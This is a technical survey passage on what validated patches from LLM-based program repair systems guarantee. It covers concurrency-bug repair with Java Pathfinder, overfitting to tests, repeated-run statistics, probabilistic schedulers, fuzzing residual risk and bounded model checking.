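# Soundness and completeness of LLM-based program repair: what a validated patch does and does not guarantee

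## How a model and a checker repair a program, and what soundness and completeness mean

Automated program repair aims to fix bugs without a programmer writing the fix. A repair system takes a faulty program and returns a patch, a change to the source code. Earlier systems built patches by deleting lines or copying them from elsewhere in the same program, while many current ones use a large language model (LLM) to write the change. Either way, the patch starts as a guess, and a second component accepts or rejects it.

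That component is the checker. It can be a test suite, a fuzzer (which runs the program on many generated inputs), a static analyser (which inspects the code without running it), a model checker (which systematically explores the states a program can reach) or a prover. Provers and model checkers check the program against a specification, a precise statement of what it must do. Every checker also needs an oracle, the rule for distinguishing right behaviour from wrong. An oracle can be as strict as an exact expected output or as loose as "no crash".

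A validated patch is one that the system's own checker has accepted, while a correct patch removes the bug and keeps the program's other intended behaviour. Most of what can go wrong in automated repair involves a patch that is one but not the other.

### The repair loop

ConFixAgent, which Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) present in *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor*, repairs concurrency bugs in Java programs. Such bugs arise when several threads (strands of execution that share memory) take their steps in an order that causes an error. Each possible order is called an interleaving. The same program can run correctly many times on the same input and then fail because the scheduler picked a different interleaving.

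One of their examples is a bank account with two methods, `withdraw` and `deposit`. Each reads the balance into a temporary variable, changes that variable and writes it back. Suppose the balance is 100, one thread withdraws 30 and another deposits 50. The result should be 120. But the threads can interleave like this:

1. `withdraw` reads 100.
2. `deposit` reads 100.
3. `withdraw` writes 70.
4. `deposit` writes 150.

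The withdrawal has vanished. Neither method contains a wrong line, and a programmer reading either one alone would find nothing to fix.

The loop begins with detection, for which ConFixAgent uses Java Pathfinder (JPF), a tool that runs a Java program under different interleavings. JPF's oracle consists of three symptoms: a violated assertion, an uncaught exception, or a deadlock, in which threads wait for each other forever. A wrong balance produces none of these by itself, so the lost withdrawal counts as a failure only if someone has written an assertion about the balance.

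The next step is to locate the bug. A bug report from JPF contains the stack trace of the failure, but the cause of a race can be far from the code in that trace. ConFixAgent therefore cuts the program down to the code that might matter and has the model find the bug there. Its extractor builds a graph of all reads and writes, with an arrow wherever the code forces one to happen before another. If two threads can access the same memory location, at least one of them writes, and no path of arrows orders the two accesses, the extractor keeps the methods involved. It also keeps methods whose locks could deadlock, methods that start or end threads, and every method that calls one already kept. Callers are useful to keep because the repair can belong in a caller. In a producer-consumer program called `nested_monitor`, for example, the consumer waits inside a small method, `down`, while still holding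 the buffer's lock, which blocks the producer that should wake it. The model's repair leaves `down` unchanged and removes the locking from the two methods that call it.

The model then proposes a patch. Its prompt contains a task description, the extracted code, JPF's bug report, instructions and an answer format. The instructions are to fix the bug without changing any function's purpose, altering unrelated code or introducing new bugs such as deadlocks. The main experiments used the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which is now old, but the design does not depend on it. The repair for the bank account adds Java's `synchronized` keyword to both methods, so a thread must take the object's lock before entering either one. While one thread is inside `withdraw`, no other can enter `deposit` on the same object, which makes the four-step interleaving above impossible.

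ConFixAgent applies the patch, compiles the program and checks it with JPF again. For this check, Li and colleagues ran the repaired program 100 times under random thread scheduling. If the compiler or JPF reports an error, ConFixAgent sends the report back to the model with a request to revise the fix. The loop stops when a patch passes or after five failed attempts. In their evaluation, they also manually reviewed every final patch for changes to the program's intended behaviour. This review is not part of the loop, so anyone who uses the tool without it has only JPF's result.

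Other systems follow similar steps with different components. In *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, Martinez and Franch (2026) examined 80 repair systems that compete on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real issues from 12 Python projects. They divide the work into preprocessing, reproducing the issue, locating it, decomposing the task, generating patches, verifying them and ranking the candidates. Reproduction is a separate stage because a SWE-Bench task includes a written issue but no test that exposes the bug, so a system that uses such a test has to write it. Systems that repair security vulnerabilities often start from a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers the vulnerability, and replay it after patching to check whether the failure is gone.

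### Soundness and completeness, as properties and as rates

A repair system is sound if every patch it validates is correct. It is complete if it finds a correct patch for every bug. Both definitions are all-or-nothing, so one wrong patch among a million validated ones makes a system unsound. Neither property is very useful alone. For example, a system that rejects every patch is sound because it never validates a wrong one, but it repairs nothing.

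Li and colleagues define the terms in nearly this way and state that ConFixAgent, like other LLM-based repair methods, guarantees neither soundness nor completeness. In practice, then, it is useful to measure how close a system comes to each. The false validation rate, which is the share of validated patches that are incorrect, measures how far a system falls short of soundness. For ConFixAgent it was about one in twenty. The share of all bugs that a system correctly repairs measures completeness.

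A hypothetical system tries to repair 100 bugs. It produces a validated patch for 60 of them, and 45 of those patches are correct. Like ConFixAgent, it allows five attempts per bug, so the 40 bugs without a validated patch use 200 candidates, all rejected. The other 60 bugs use 100 candidates in total, of which 60 are accepted and 40 rejected. We assume for simplicity that all 240 rejected candidates are wrong.

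| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bugs with a validated patch | 60 of 100 bugs | 60% |
| Completeness | 45 correctly repaired of 100 bugs | 45% |
| False validation rate | 15 incorrect of 60 validated patches | 25% |
| False acceptance rate | 15 accepted of 255 incorrect candidates | 5.9% |

Of the four numbers, a system can compute only the 60% itself. It is also the least informative, because it counts 15 mistakes along with 45 repairs.

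The last two rows divide the same 15 mistakes by different totals. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that the checker accepts, while the false validation rate is the share of patches delivered to the user that are wrong. The checker stops 94% of wrong patches, but a quarter of this system's output is still wrong because the model proposed so many more wrong patches than right ones.

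The relation is easy to write down. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are correct, *a* the false acceptance rate, and *r* the share of correct candidates that the checker refuses. (Each such refusal is a false rejection.) Then

false validation rate = *a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *r*)*p*].

In the example, *p* is 15% and *r* is zero, which gives the false validation rate of 25%. With the same checker, the rate drops to 5.6% if the model's candidates are correct half the time, and rises to 53% if they are correct 5% of the time. The checker's error rate alone therefore doesn't determine how reliable validated patches are. Nor does a low false validation rate show that the checker is good, since it may be the result of a good model paired with a poor checker.

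Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which patches are correct, but usually no complete specification exists. *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) describes the common arrangement, in which the system gets tests, assertions or known vulnerabilities as a partial specification, and people then check by hand which of the passing patches are correct. Evaluators often compare the patch with a reference patch, the fix that the program's developers wrote or approved. They may use differential testing, which means running both versions on the same inputs and comparing their behaviour.

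However, a reference patch is only one of several correct answers. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which had different code from the developers' version. Requiring a patch to match the reference code is therefore too strict. A difference in behaviour is a reason to examine the patch more closely, but it doesn't prove the patch wrong, since the requirement may permit both behaviours.

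A correct patch also doesn't have to produce a correct program. *Toward a theory of program repair* gives the usual density of faults as about a dozen per thousand lines of code, and argues that a repair should make a program more correct than it was, even if other faults remain. On that view, a patch that fixes the bank account's race is good even if the interest calculation next to it is wrong, but not if the patch breaks an interest calculation that used to work.

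### How researchers came to separate plausible from correct

The repair literature calls a patch "plausible" when it passes all the tests given to the system, and for years the field counted plausible patches as repairs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the archived output of three well-known systems. The best known, GenProg, evolved patches by random mutation and kept those that passed the tests. Its developers had reported 414 patches, covering 55 of 105 bugs. When Qi and colleagues reran the patched programs and compared their outputs with the correct ones, they found that only 110 patches were plausible and only five were correct, covering two bugs. By the definitions above, GenProg's false validation rate was about 99% and its completeness about 2%. Completeness would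 be somewhat higher without the 36 of the 105 bugs that turned out to be deliberate changes of functionality.

The 304 implausible patches had passed because the test scripts were faulty. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, not what it wrote to the output file. For the PHP language, the test script was itself a PHP program, and the harness ran it on the patched interpreter, so a patch could break the script used to test it. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. One deleted an overflow check in libtiff, which reopened an old security hole.

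Qi and colleagues then repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and reran GenProg. It found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests against those too, it found none. The stricter checker removed the false validations but did not improve completeness, because a checker cannot accept correct patches that the search never produces.

In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the problem under controlled conditions in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*. They collected 998 buggy versions of small C programs from a beginners' course, each with two independently made test suites. GenProg repaired the programs using the instructor's tests. The researchers kept the other suite as a held-out check, meaning that its content and results played no part in producing or choosing the patch. The median patch passed every test used to build it but only 75% of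 the held-out tests. They called this overfitting, a term from machine learning. The students' own fixes also overfitted, so the problem is not unique to automated repair.

According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), researchers seldom used actual correctness as a criterion before the work of Smith and colleagues. Eleven years after that work, Wu and colleagues find the same problem in coding agents that write their own tests and revise their code after seeing the results.

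### Two opposite uses of "sound"

Li and colleagues write that JPF is sound but not complete, and on the same page they report that their system, which relies on JPF, is not sound. Both statements are right. They call JPF sound because every bug it reports is real. The number of possible interleavings grows too fast for any tool to run them all, so JPF misses some bugs, which is why they call it not complete.

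Researchers in static analysis use "sound" in the opposite sense. *Abstract Interpretation Repair* calls an analyser sound when it catches every true alarm, even if it also raises false ones. Such an analyser misses no bugs within its scope.

Both camps take from logic the idea that a method is sound if whatever it establishes is true, but they apply it to different claims. For a bug detector, the claim is "this program has a bug", so false alarms make it unsound. For a verifier, the claim is "this program has no bug of this kind", so missed bugs make it unsound. A repair loop uses a bug detector as a verifier, because it treats a patch as good when JPF finds nothing. JPF's freedom from false alarms doesn't stop the loop from accepting a patch with a bug that JPF missed.

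Suppose the model had put `synchronized` on `withdraw` and forgotten `deposit`. The race would remain, because a thread could enter `deposit` without the lock. If none of the 100 random schedules hit the bad interleaving, JPF would report nothing and the loop would validate the patch. JPF would still be "sound" in Li and colleagues' sense, because it raised no false alarm, but the repair system would have accepted a faulty patch, which a sound repair system never does.

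Li and colleagues rightly list JPF's missed bugs among the limits on ConFixAgent's completeness, since a bug that JPF doesn't detect never enters the repair loop. But JPF can also miss bugs in a patched program, so the loop can accept a wrong patch. They use "sound" in another sense for their extractor, which would be sound if every method it kept were necessary for the repair. That property doesn't directly affect whether patches are correct.

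When a tool's documentation calls it sound, it helps to check whether that means it misses no bugs or raises no false alarms. Missing no bugs supports a repair system's soundness, while raising no false alarms supports its completeness, because a false alarm on a correct patch causes the system to reject it wrongly.

### Why no general system can have both

No repair system can be both sound and complete for arbitrary programs and specifications. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops (the halting problem).

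The same result holds for program repair. For any program Q, we can specify a second program that must return 1 if Q eventually halts and 0 if Q runs forever. If a repair system is given a faulty version that returns 2, a correct patch exists, because one of "return 1" and "return 0" must meet the specification. A sound and complete system would always find the right one, which would show whether Q halts. No algorithm can determine that for every Q, so no repair system can be both sound and complete.

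That specification is contrived, but the same limit applies to ordinary ones. Rice's theorem generalises Turing's result to show that no algorithm can decide any property of the function a program computes, unless all programs have that property or none do. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (Al-Bataineh, 2026) applies this to patches. Meeting a specification on every input is such a property, so no algorithm can decide it for every patch. One of the paper's examples contains a loop that halves even numbers, replaces an odd *n* by 3*n* + 1, and stops when it reaches 1. The program passes its two tests, but the termination prover 2LS returned "unknown" when used to check whether the loop always ends.

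Al-Bataineh concludes that overfitting is inherent to the problem and that better engineering cannot remove it in general. This is correct, but the theorem rules out only having soundness and completeness together. Soundness alone is still possible. A checker that accepts a patch only when it has a proof will validate no patch that violates the specification, although it will also reject correct patches that it cannot prove. The theorem also does not determine how often validation goes wrong. Computability theory did not require the libtiff scripts to ignore the output, and a false validation rate, whether 99% or 5%, depends on the particular tests and models.

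The argument does not apply to several restricted cases. Al-Bataineh names code without loops, verification up to a fixed bound, and finite input domains, where a checker can try every input. *Rice's Theorem*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, uses an example to show why a bound helps. A checker can easily decide whether a program halts within five steps by running it for five steps.

Researchers have built repair systems within such limits. *Model and Program Repair via SAT Solving* (2007) treats a program as a finite graph of states and transitions. Its algorithm writes a logical formula that has a solution exactly when deleting parts of the graph can leave one with the required property. A solver then either finds a solution, which gives the repair, or shows that none exists. *Cost-Aware Automatic Program Repair* (2013) gives a sound and complete algorithm for Boolean programs, whose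 variables can only be true or false. *Sound and Complete Mutation-Based Program Repair* (Rothenberg and Grumberg) uses a predefined list of small code changes and a bounded notion of correctness. Rothenberg (2016) summarises the guarantee as returning every correct program and no incorrect ones.

"Every" here means every program that the listed changes can produce. If the method returns nothing, no combination of those changes works, but a different kind of repair may still exist.

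An LLM-based system can adopt the restrictions on checking, for instance by verifying patches up to a bound, and get a guarantee within that bound. The restriction on proposing patches does not suit an LLM. The methods above are complete because they try every edit on a list, but a model samples from an open-ended space of possible edits, so five failed attempts do not show that a sixth would fail. Even with a perfect checker in place of JPF, ConFixAgent would be sound but incomplete.

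## Checks that run the program: how a surviving bug goes untriggered

Most repair systems check a patch by running the patched program and looking for errors. This can detect a bug only if a run triggers it. A run's behavior depends on the input, the interleaving of any threads, and conditions such as the clock, the network and data left over from earlier runs. A pass means that the oracle found nothing wrong in the executions that took place, so any claim about other executions needs a further argument.

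### What a pass covers

| Check | What varies between runs | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| PoC replay | Nothing the checker controls | One input that used to trigger the failure |
| Regression tests | The input, from a list someone wrote | The list and its expected results |
| Fuzzing | The input, often millions of times | The method of generating inputs |
| Exploring interleavings | The order in which threads take their steps | The input |

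Replaying a PoC shows only that one input no longer causes the failure. The patch may have removed the bug, or it may have blocked only that input and a few like it, which is why pass rates on the benchmark PatchBench fall when evaluators try more crashing inputs. Regression tests, which the program should pass both before and after a change, show only that the patch kept the behaviour they test. A fuzzer tries far more inputs than a person could write, but usually with a loose oracle such as "no crash".

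For programs with threads, *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025) distinguishes controlled concurrency testing, which explores the interleavings of one input, from concurrency fuzzing, which searches inputs and interleavings together. Some bugs need both an unusual input and an unusual interleaving. A fuzzer that runs each input once will probably miss such a bug, and so will controlled testing that uses only an ordinary input.

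### One ordering at Google

A single execution is an especially weak check for one class of bugs at Google. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested a repair agent called Passerine on 178 bugs from the company's issue tracker. Passerine used Gemini 1.5 Pro and had 20 independent attempts at each bug.

Fifty of the bugs were order-dependent tests, which pass or fail depending on which other tests ran before them. In one report, a test case always failed unless another had run first, perhaps because the other one set up some shared state. Each report gave one ordering that failed. To check a patch, the researchers ran that ordering again and counted the patch as plausible if it now succeeded. They then compared plausible patches by hand with the developers' fixes, looking for equivalent behaviour. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

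| Kind of bug | Bugs | With a plausible patch | With an equivalent patch | Plausible patches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-dependent tests | 50 | 34 (68%) | 12 (24%) | 22 of 34 (65%) |
| Found by sanitizers | 50 | 39 (78%) | 31 (62%) | 8 of 39 (21%) |
| Reported by people | 78 | 20 (25.6%) | 14 (17.9%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

Sanitizers check a running program for errors such as out-of-bounds memory access. Their reports led to far fewer misleading passes than the order-dependent tests did. Rondon and colleagues suspect that checking only one test order was too lenient and suggest trying more. Ten test cases can run in 3,628,800 orders, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical. A handful of random orders should still expose many patches that work only in the reported order.

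For bugs reported by people, the check used tests from the developers' fix, which the agent could not see. Rondon and colleagues call the resulting gap of about 8 percentage points small, but 30% of the bugs with a plausible patch had no patch equivalent to the developers' fix. These figures count bugs instead of patches, so they are not false validation rates. A bug with one good patch and ten bad ones counts as a success. But some patches that differ from the developers' fix may be correct.

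### Complete and incomplete searches of interleavings

A checker can sometimes try every interleaving. In the bank account example, each thread reads the balance once and writes it once, which gives six possible orders. Four of them lose either the deposit or the withdrawal. If JPF explores every possible order in the patched program and finds no violated assertion, exception or deadlock, then no interleaving can cause one for these inputs. This is a proof by exhaustion, but only for the given inputs and oracle. It doesn't cover a third thread, a different amount or a wrong balance that no assertion checks.

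The number of interleavings grows quickly. Two threads with ten steps each have 184,756, and two with 20 steps each have about 138 billion. Model checkers save work by skipping states they have already visited, but large programs still exhaust the available time or memory, a problem known as state explosion. If a search stops early, "no errors found" applies only to the interleavings it reached, so anyone who relies on a model checker's result should find out whether the search was complete.

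When testers cannot search every interleaving, they have to choose which ones to try. *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (2012) contrasts exhaustive exploration, which can establish that certain bugs are absent, with randomised schedulers, which can only find them with some probability. Randomised schedulers cover much of a program in relatively few runs, and according to *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* they tend to do better than systematic search on large programs. ConFixAgent's final check consists of 100 runs under random scheduling.

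### How often ConFixAgent's check missed

Li and colleagues audited the patches that passed this check. They used GPT-4 and ran ConFixAgent five times on each of 43 programs, both with and without its context extractor.

| Share of patches that passed JPF | With extractor | Without extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in total | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| Wrong because JPF failed to trigger the bug | 2.3% | 2.1% |
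| Wrong because the model changed the program's meaning | 3.1% | 3.5% |

More runs or a better scheduler can help when JPF fails to trigger a bug, because some interleaving would produce a symptom that JPF detects. If the model has instead changed what the program is supposed to do, the patched program may never show such a symptom, and the patch would then pass even a complete search. More than half of the wrong patches changed the program's intended behaviour in this way, so perfect exploration would have lowered the false validation rate only to about 3%.

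Five runs of 43 programs yield at most 215 validated patches, so 5.4% is at most 12 patches, and a confidence interval around it would be wide. The difference between the two columns is too small to support a conclusion.

The 2.3% probably also understates how often JPF would miss bugs in ordinary use. Li and colleagues left out ten candidate programs because JPF could not detect their bugs, so JPF had already triggered the bug at least once in every program that remained. On the excluded programs, JPF would have passed a patch that changed nothing. A human reviewer may also miss an interleaving too rare to appear in 100 runs.

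In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed JPF's bug report from the model's prompt, and the repair rate stayed at 76%. This shows that the model can write a patch without the report. They conclude that JPF's missed bugs have only a minor effect, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when JPF misses a bug while checking a patch, which is the question the audit addresses.

### What repeated clean runs show

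Suppose a patched program still has a bug that shows itself with probability *p* in each run. If the runs are independent, the probability that all *n* of them come out clean is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance of failure per run (*p*) | Bug survives 100 runs | Survives 1,000 runs | Survives 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | almost never | almost never |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost never |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
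| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

A hundred runs are likely to catch a bug that makes one run in 20 fail, but they will probably miss one that makes one run in 1,000 fail. The rarer bug can still matter a great deal, because a service that executes the code a million times a day would see about 1,000 failures a day.

The largest failure rate *p* that would still give 100 clean runs at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. So after 100 clean runs, the failure rate is below about 3% at 95% confidence. For *n* clean runs, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

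The 95% confidence level means that the check would have caught a bug with a 3% failure rate in 95 cases out of 100. It is not the probability that the patch is correct, which also depends on how often the model writes correct patches, as the formula for the false validation rate shows.

Measuring how often the unpatched program fails under the same check helps in choosing how many times to run the patched one. If the unpatched program fails in one run out of 200, a patch that does nothing has a 61% chance of passing 100 runs and a 5% chance of passing 600. This gives only a minimum number of runs, because a partial fix can make the bug rarer without removing it.

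All these calculations assume that the runs are independent and take place under the conditions in which people will use the program. Both assumptions often fail. A thousand runs on an idle test machine may repeat nearly the same thread schedule, whereas a busy server switches between threads at other points. If the failure needs a condition that the test never creates, *p* is zero in testing, whatever its value in production.

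### A thousand runs at Uber

One race with such a condition comes from Uber. *DR.FIX* (Behrang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses an LLM and a database of past fixes to repair data races in the company's Go code. A data race occurs when two threads can access the same memory, nothing orders the accesses, and at least one of them is a write.

In one race that Dr.Fix repaired, a function starts a second thread to evaluate a risk, then waits for either the result or a deadline. Normally the result arrives first, which guarantees that the second thread has finished writing to a shared error variable. If the deadline passes first, the function reads that variable while the second thread may still be writing to it. A test in which the result always arrives in time will never trigger this race, however often it runs. The repair gives the second thread its own error variable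 and sends the value back over a channel.

To check a patch, Dr.Fix builds the program and runs each test in the patched packages 1,000 times with Go's race detector on. The patch passes if the tests succeed and the detector doesn't report the race in any run. Since a package may contain several races, Dr.Fix identifies the one it is fixing by a fingerprint made from the function names in the detector's report. By the arithmetic above, 1,000 clean runs put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the chance of a detectable failure per run.

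The race detector also reports unsynchronized accesses in runs where the program gives the right answer. For the unpatched bank account, it could raise an alarm as soon as two threads used the balance without a common lock, while a check on the final balance would fail only if one of the bad interleavings occurred. A more sensitive oracle raises *p*, which can help more than adding many runs.

But a concurrent program can be free of races and still be incorrect. Suppose a patch took the lock to read the balance, released it, and took it again to write the new balance. The lock would protect every access, so the detector would report no race. Another thread could still change the balance between the read and the write, and the withdrawal could be lost as before. This type of bug is called an atomicity violation, because other threads can interrupt steps that should happen as one unit.

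Over 18 months, Dr.Fix produced validated patches for 224 of 404 reproducible races, and developers accepted 193 of them (86%). Developers rejected some of the other 31 because they preferred more readable code or a broader redesign, and rejected others as incorrect even though they had passed validation. The 14% rejection rate therefore doesn't measure how often validation passes an incorrect patch. Acceptance doesn't prove correctness either, since a reviewer can also miss a rare interleaving.

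Behrang and colleagues call a clean result "necessary, but not a sufficient condition" for a fix, though they have found 1,000 repetitions to be a reliable indicator. Uber's testing gives reason for caution because it finds 5 to 15 new races a day, some in new code and some because the tests happened to run under a different schedule.

### Schedulers with a guaranteed chance of finding a bug

A tester can choose schedules in a way that guarantees some minimum *p*, instead of relying on the operating system to produce the right one. Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010) showed how to do this with probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT) in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*.

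It relies on bug depth, the smallest number of ordering constraints that are enough to trigger a bug. If a program fails whenever one thread uses an object before another has created it, the bug has depth 1. The bank account bug has depth 2, because each thread must read the balance before the other writes it.

Take a program with at most *n* threads and *k* steps in total. To look for bugs of depth *d*, PCT does the following in each run:

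1. It gives the threads random priorities.
2. It picks *d* − 1 of the *k* steps at random as change points.
3. It always runs the highest-priority thread that is not waiting for something. When execution reaches a change point, the current thread drops to a priority below all the initial ones.

Each run then finds a given bug of depth *d* with probability at least

1 / (*n* · *k*^(*d* − 1)).

The factor 1/*n* comes from the first constraint. An event will wait until another has happened if the thread that should be late has the lowest priority of all *n* threads. Each further constraint needs a switch at the right moment, and a randomly placed change point falls on the right step with probability 1/*k*. The full proof defines a second scheduler that knows the constraints and makes exactly the right choices, then calculates how often PCT makes the same choices by chance.

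If we count only the two reads and two writes of the bank account, then *n* is 2, *k* is 4 and *d* is 2, so PCT guarantees at least a one in eight chance of finding the bug. The actual chance is one in four, because PCT finds the bug whenever the change point falls right after the first read, whichever thread goes first.

Choosing a thread at random at every step can be much less effective than PCT. Suppose a failure occurs only if one thread completes 12 steps before another takes its first. A scheduler that flips a coin at every step has a 1 in 4,096 chance of producing that order, while PCT has a 1 in 2 chance because it only has to rank the first thread higher.

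Burckhardt and colleagues compared PCT with stress testing, which runs a program repeatedly under heavy load, and with a method that inserts random delays. They ran each program a million times with PCT and a million times under stress. These are the chances of triggering the known bug in one run for four of the programs:

| Program | Stress testing | Random delays | PCT, measured | PCT, guaranteed |
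|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splash-FFT | 6% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Pbzip2 | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0.01% |
| Work-stealing queue | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Dryad | 0 | 0 | 16% | 0.002% |

Three of these bugs never appeared in a million stress runs. For one of them, in the compression program Pbzip2, that result would put the failure rate at no more than about three in a million, yet the bug appeared in 70% of runs under PCT. The rates differ because *p* depends on the scheduler as well as the bug, so a clean result under one scheduler is weak evidence about the failure rate under another.

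PCT usually did much better than its guarantee, since there is often more than one way to trigger a bug. But it can need many runs too. Its chance of triggering the work-stealing queue bug was 0.2% per run, so 100 runs would miss that bug 82% of the time.

The guarantee holds only if the tester supplies an input that can trigger the bug, *n* and *k* are large enough for the program, the oracle detects the failure, and the bug's depth is no greater than the depth PCT is set to find. The last condition is a particular problem when checking patches, because a bad patch can make a bug deeper.

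In one of the paper's examples, a thread may use an object before another thread has created it, which is a bug of depth 1. A variation adds a flag that the using thread checks first, but the creating thread sets the flag just before creating the object instead of just after. Burckhardt and colleagues present this as a harder bug, but a model could also easily make this mistake in a patch. The program now fails only if the using thread gets past the check and uses the object before it is created, so the depth is 2. With two threads and 1,000 steps, PCT's guaranteed chance of triggering the bug in each run falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 2,000. PCT can do no better than its guarantee on programs like this one, so the patch could pass 100 runs 95% of the time. Bringing that down to 5% would take about 6,000 runs.

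Newer schedulers improve on PCT but still miss bugs. *REINS* (2026) compares six schedulers on 52 small programs with known concurrency bugs. Its own method, in which an AI agent plans the thread schedules, exposed the bugs in 48 programs. The others ranged from 47 for the fuzzer RFF to 35 for a random walk, and two versions of PCT scored 44 and 43. A repair loop that used the random walk as its checker would have accepted an empty patch for 17 programs, and one that used the best method would have accepted it for four.

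For Java, *Fray* (2025) presents a tool that runs unmodified JUnit tests under PCT or one of several other schedulers and can replay an interleaving that failed.

### Estimating what a fuzzer has not found

After a fuzzer has run for a day on a patched program without a crash, there is still some probability that the next input will cause one. Researchers call this probability the residual risk.

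Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows an answer from ecology. A biologist who samples insects in a forest will miss some rare species, but the number of species seen exactly once gives an idea of how many more there are to find. Böhme treats each test input as an insect and the path it takes through the code as its species. The Good–Turing estimator then gives the chance that the next input takes a new path:

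number of paths seen exactly once / number of inputs tried.

If an undiscovered crash lies on an undiscovered path, the chance of finding the crash is at most the chance of finding a new path.

Böhme fuzzed the image library libjpeg-turbo with the popular fuzzer AFL. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had exercised 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had exercised 95 paths exactly once, and the estimate had fallen below one in a million. At that rate, AFL would need about 1.3 million more inputs to find one new path. By the end of a week, it had found an estimated 99.7% of the paths it could reach but had not triggered any crashes.

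The bound 3/*n* from repeated runs would put the crash rate even lower, at about 2.4 in 100 million after the first day, but it assumes that every input comes from the same source. AFL, a greybox fuzzer, keeps inputs that reach new code and builds further inputs from them. The chance of hitting a particular bug can therefore rise during the campaign, which makes the clean inputs from the first hours weaker evidence about later ones.

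The Good–Turing estimate makes the same assumption. Böhme's first experiments suggested that it still worked reasonably well for AFL. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing, which doesn't learn from earlier inputs, substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who trusts these estimators might stop far too early, when reaching the intended level of risk could take a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

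In blackbox fuzzing, the estimate can instead be too high when the estimator counts small pieces of code rather than whole paths. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth input is the first to enter a long branch. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated probability becomes 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The paper corrects this by counting the inputs that contain at least one such element. Three inputs do, so the corrected estimate is 3%.

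This correction helps, but the estimates are still rough. On four programs with real bugs, the corrected estimate of residual risk was 38 to 348 times too high, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for Good–Turing. In greybox fuzzing, the corrected method overestimated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of about 30 on average, while one older estimator was at least 100 times too low on every program. For someone checking a patch, an overestimate wastes computing time, but an underestimate can lead them to accept a vulnerable program.

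Some researchers doubt that such estimates can work at all. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that fuzzing provides little or no evidence about the vulnerabilities it has not found, for two reasons. First, it is hard to tell whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability. This matters little for Böhme's method, which counts paths instead of crashes. Second, the statistics require independence, which program outputs do not satisfy. This objection is stronger, and the large errors in greybox fuzzing support it.

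The estimates are therefore more useful for deciding when to stop fuzzing than for deciding whether a patch is safe. They also apply only to inputs that this fuzzer can generate from its starting files. An attacker deliberately searches for an input that works, so a vulnerability that random inputs trigger once in a billion tries may still be easy to exploit.

Another way to test the checker is to plant faults in the program and count how many it catches. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that this gives the best available estimate of the defects that remain after testing. The number of planted faults that survive can rank programs by how many defects they probably still contain, but it isn't a count of those defects. For a patch, the natural place for the faults is in the functions it changed, and they should include the original bug. If the checker misses many of them, passing it is weak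 evidence that the patch is correct. This method can also show, as path counts cannot, that a fuzzer executes a fault thousands of times and still misses it because the fault produces a wrong answer without a crash.

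## Checks that analyse or prove: what their guarantees cover

Some checkers analyse many executions at once, either by translating the program into logic or by examining its code without running it. Passing such a check can prove that the program has a stated property, which test runs without errors cannot do unless they cover every case. But the proof covers only that property, and an incorrect patch can have it too.

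| Check | What a pass means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checker | No execution up to a set length violates the property | Longer executions |
| Static analyser | The analyser found no bug of the kinds it looks for | Other kinds of bug, and code it cannot handle |
| Deductive prover | The program meets its specification on every input the specification allows | Whatever the specification omits or excludes |

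All three also depend on a model of the environment, such as how library functions behave when their code is unavailable to the tool. They also depend on the tool having no relevant bugs.

### How far a bounded check reaches

A bounded model checker turns the question "can this program fail within *k* steps?" into a formula. Tihanyi, Charalambous and colleagues, in *A New Era in Software Security*, describe ESBMC-AI, a repair system that pairs a language model with such a checker. Their formula amounts to

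*I*(*s*₁) ∧ *T*(*s*₁, *s*₂) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ (¬*φ*(*s*₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬*φ*(*s*ₖ)).

Each *s* is a program state, which consists of a position in the code and the values of the variables. *I* means that the first state is a possible starting point, *T* that the program can step from one state to the next, and *φ* that a state has the desired property, such as no write outside an array. The formula describes an execution that breaks the property within its first *k* states. If a solver finds values that make the formula true, those values are a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exist, the program is safe up to the bound.

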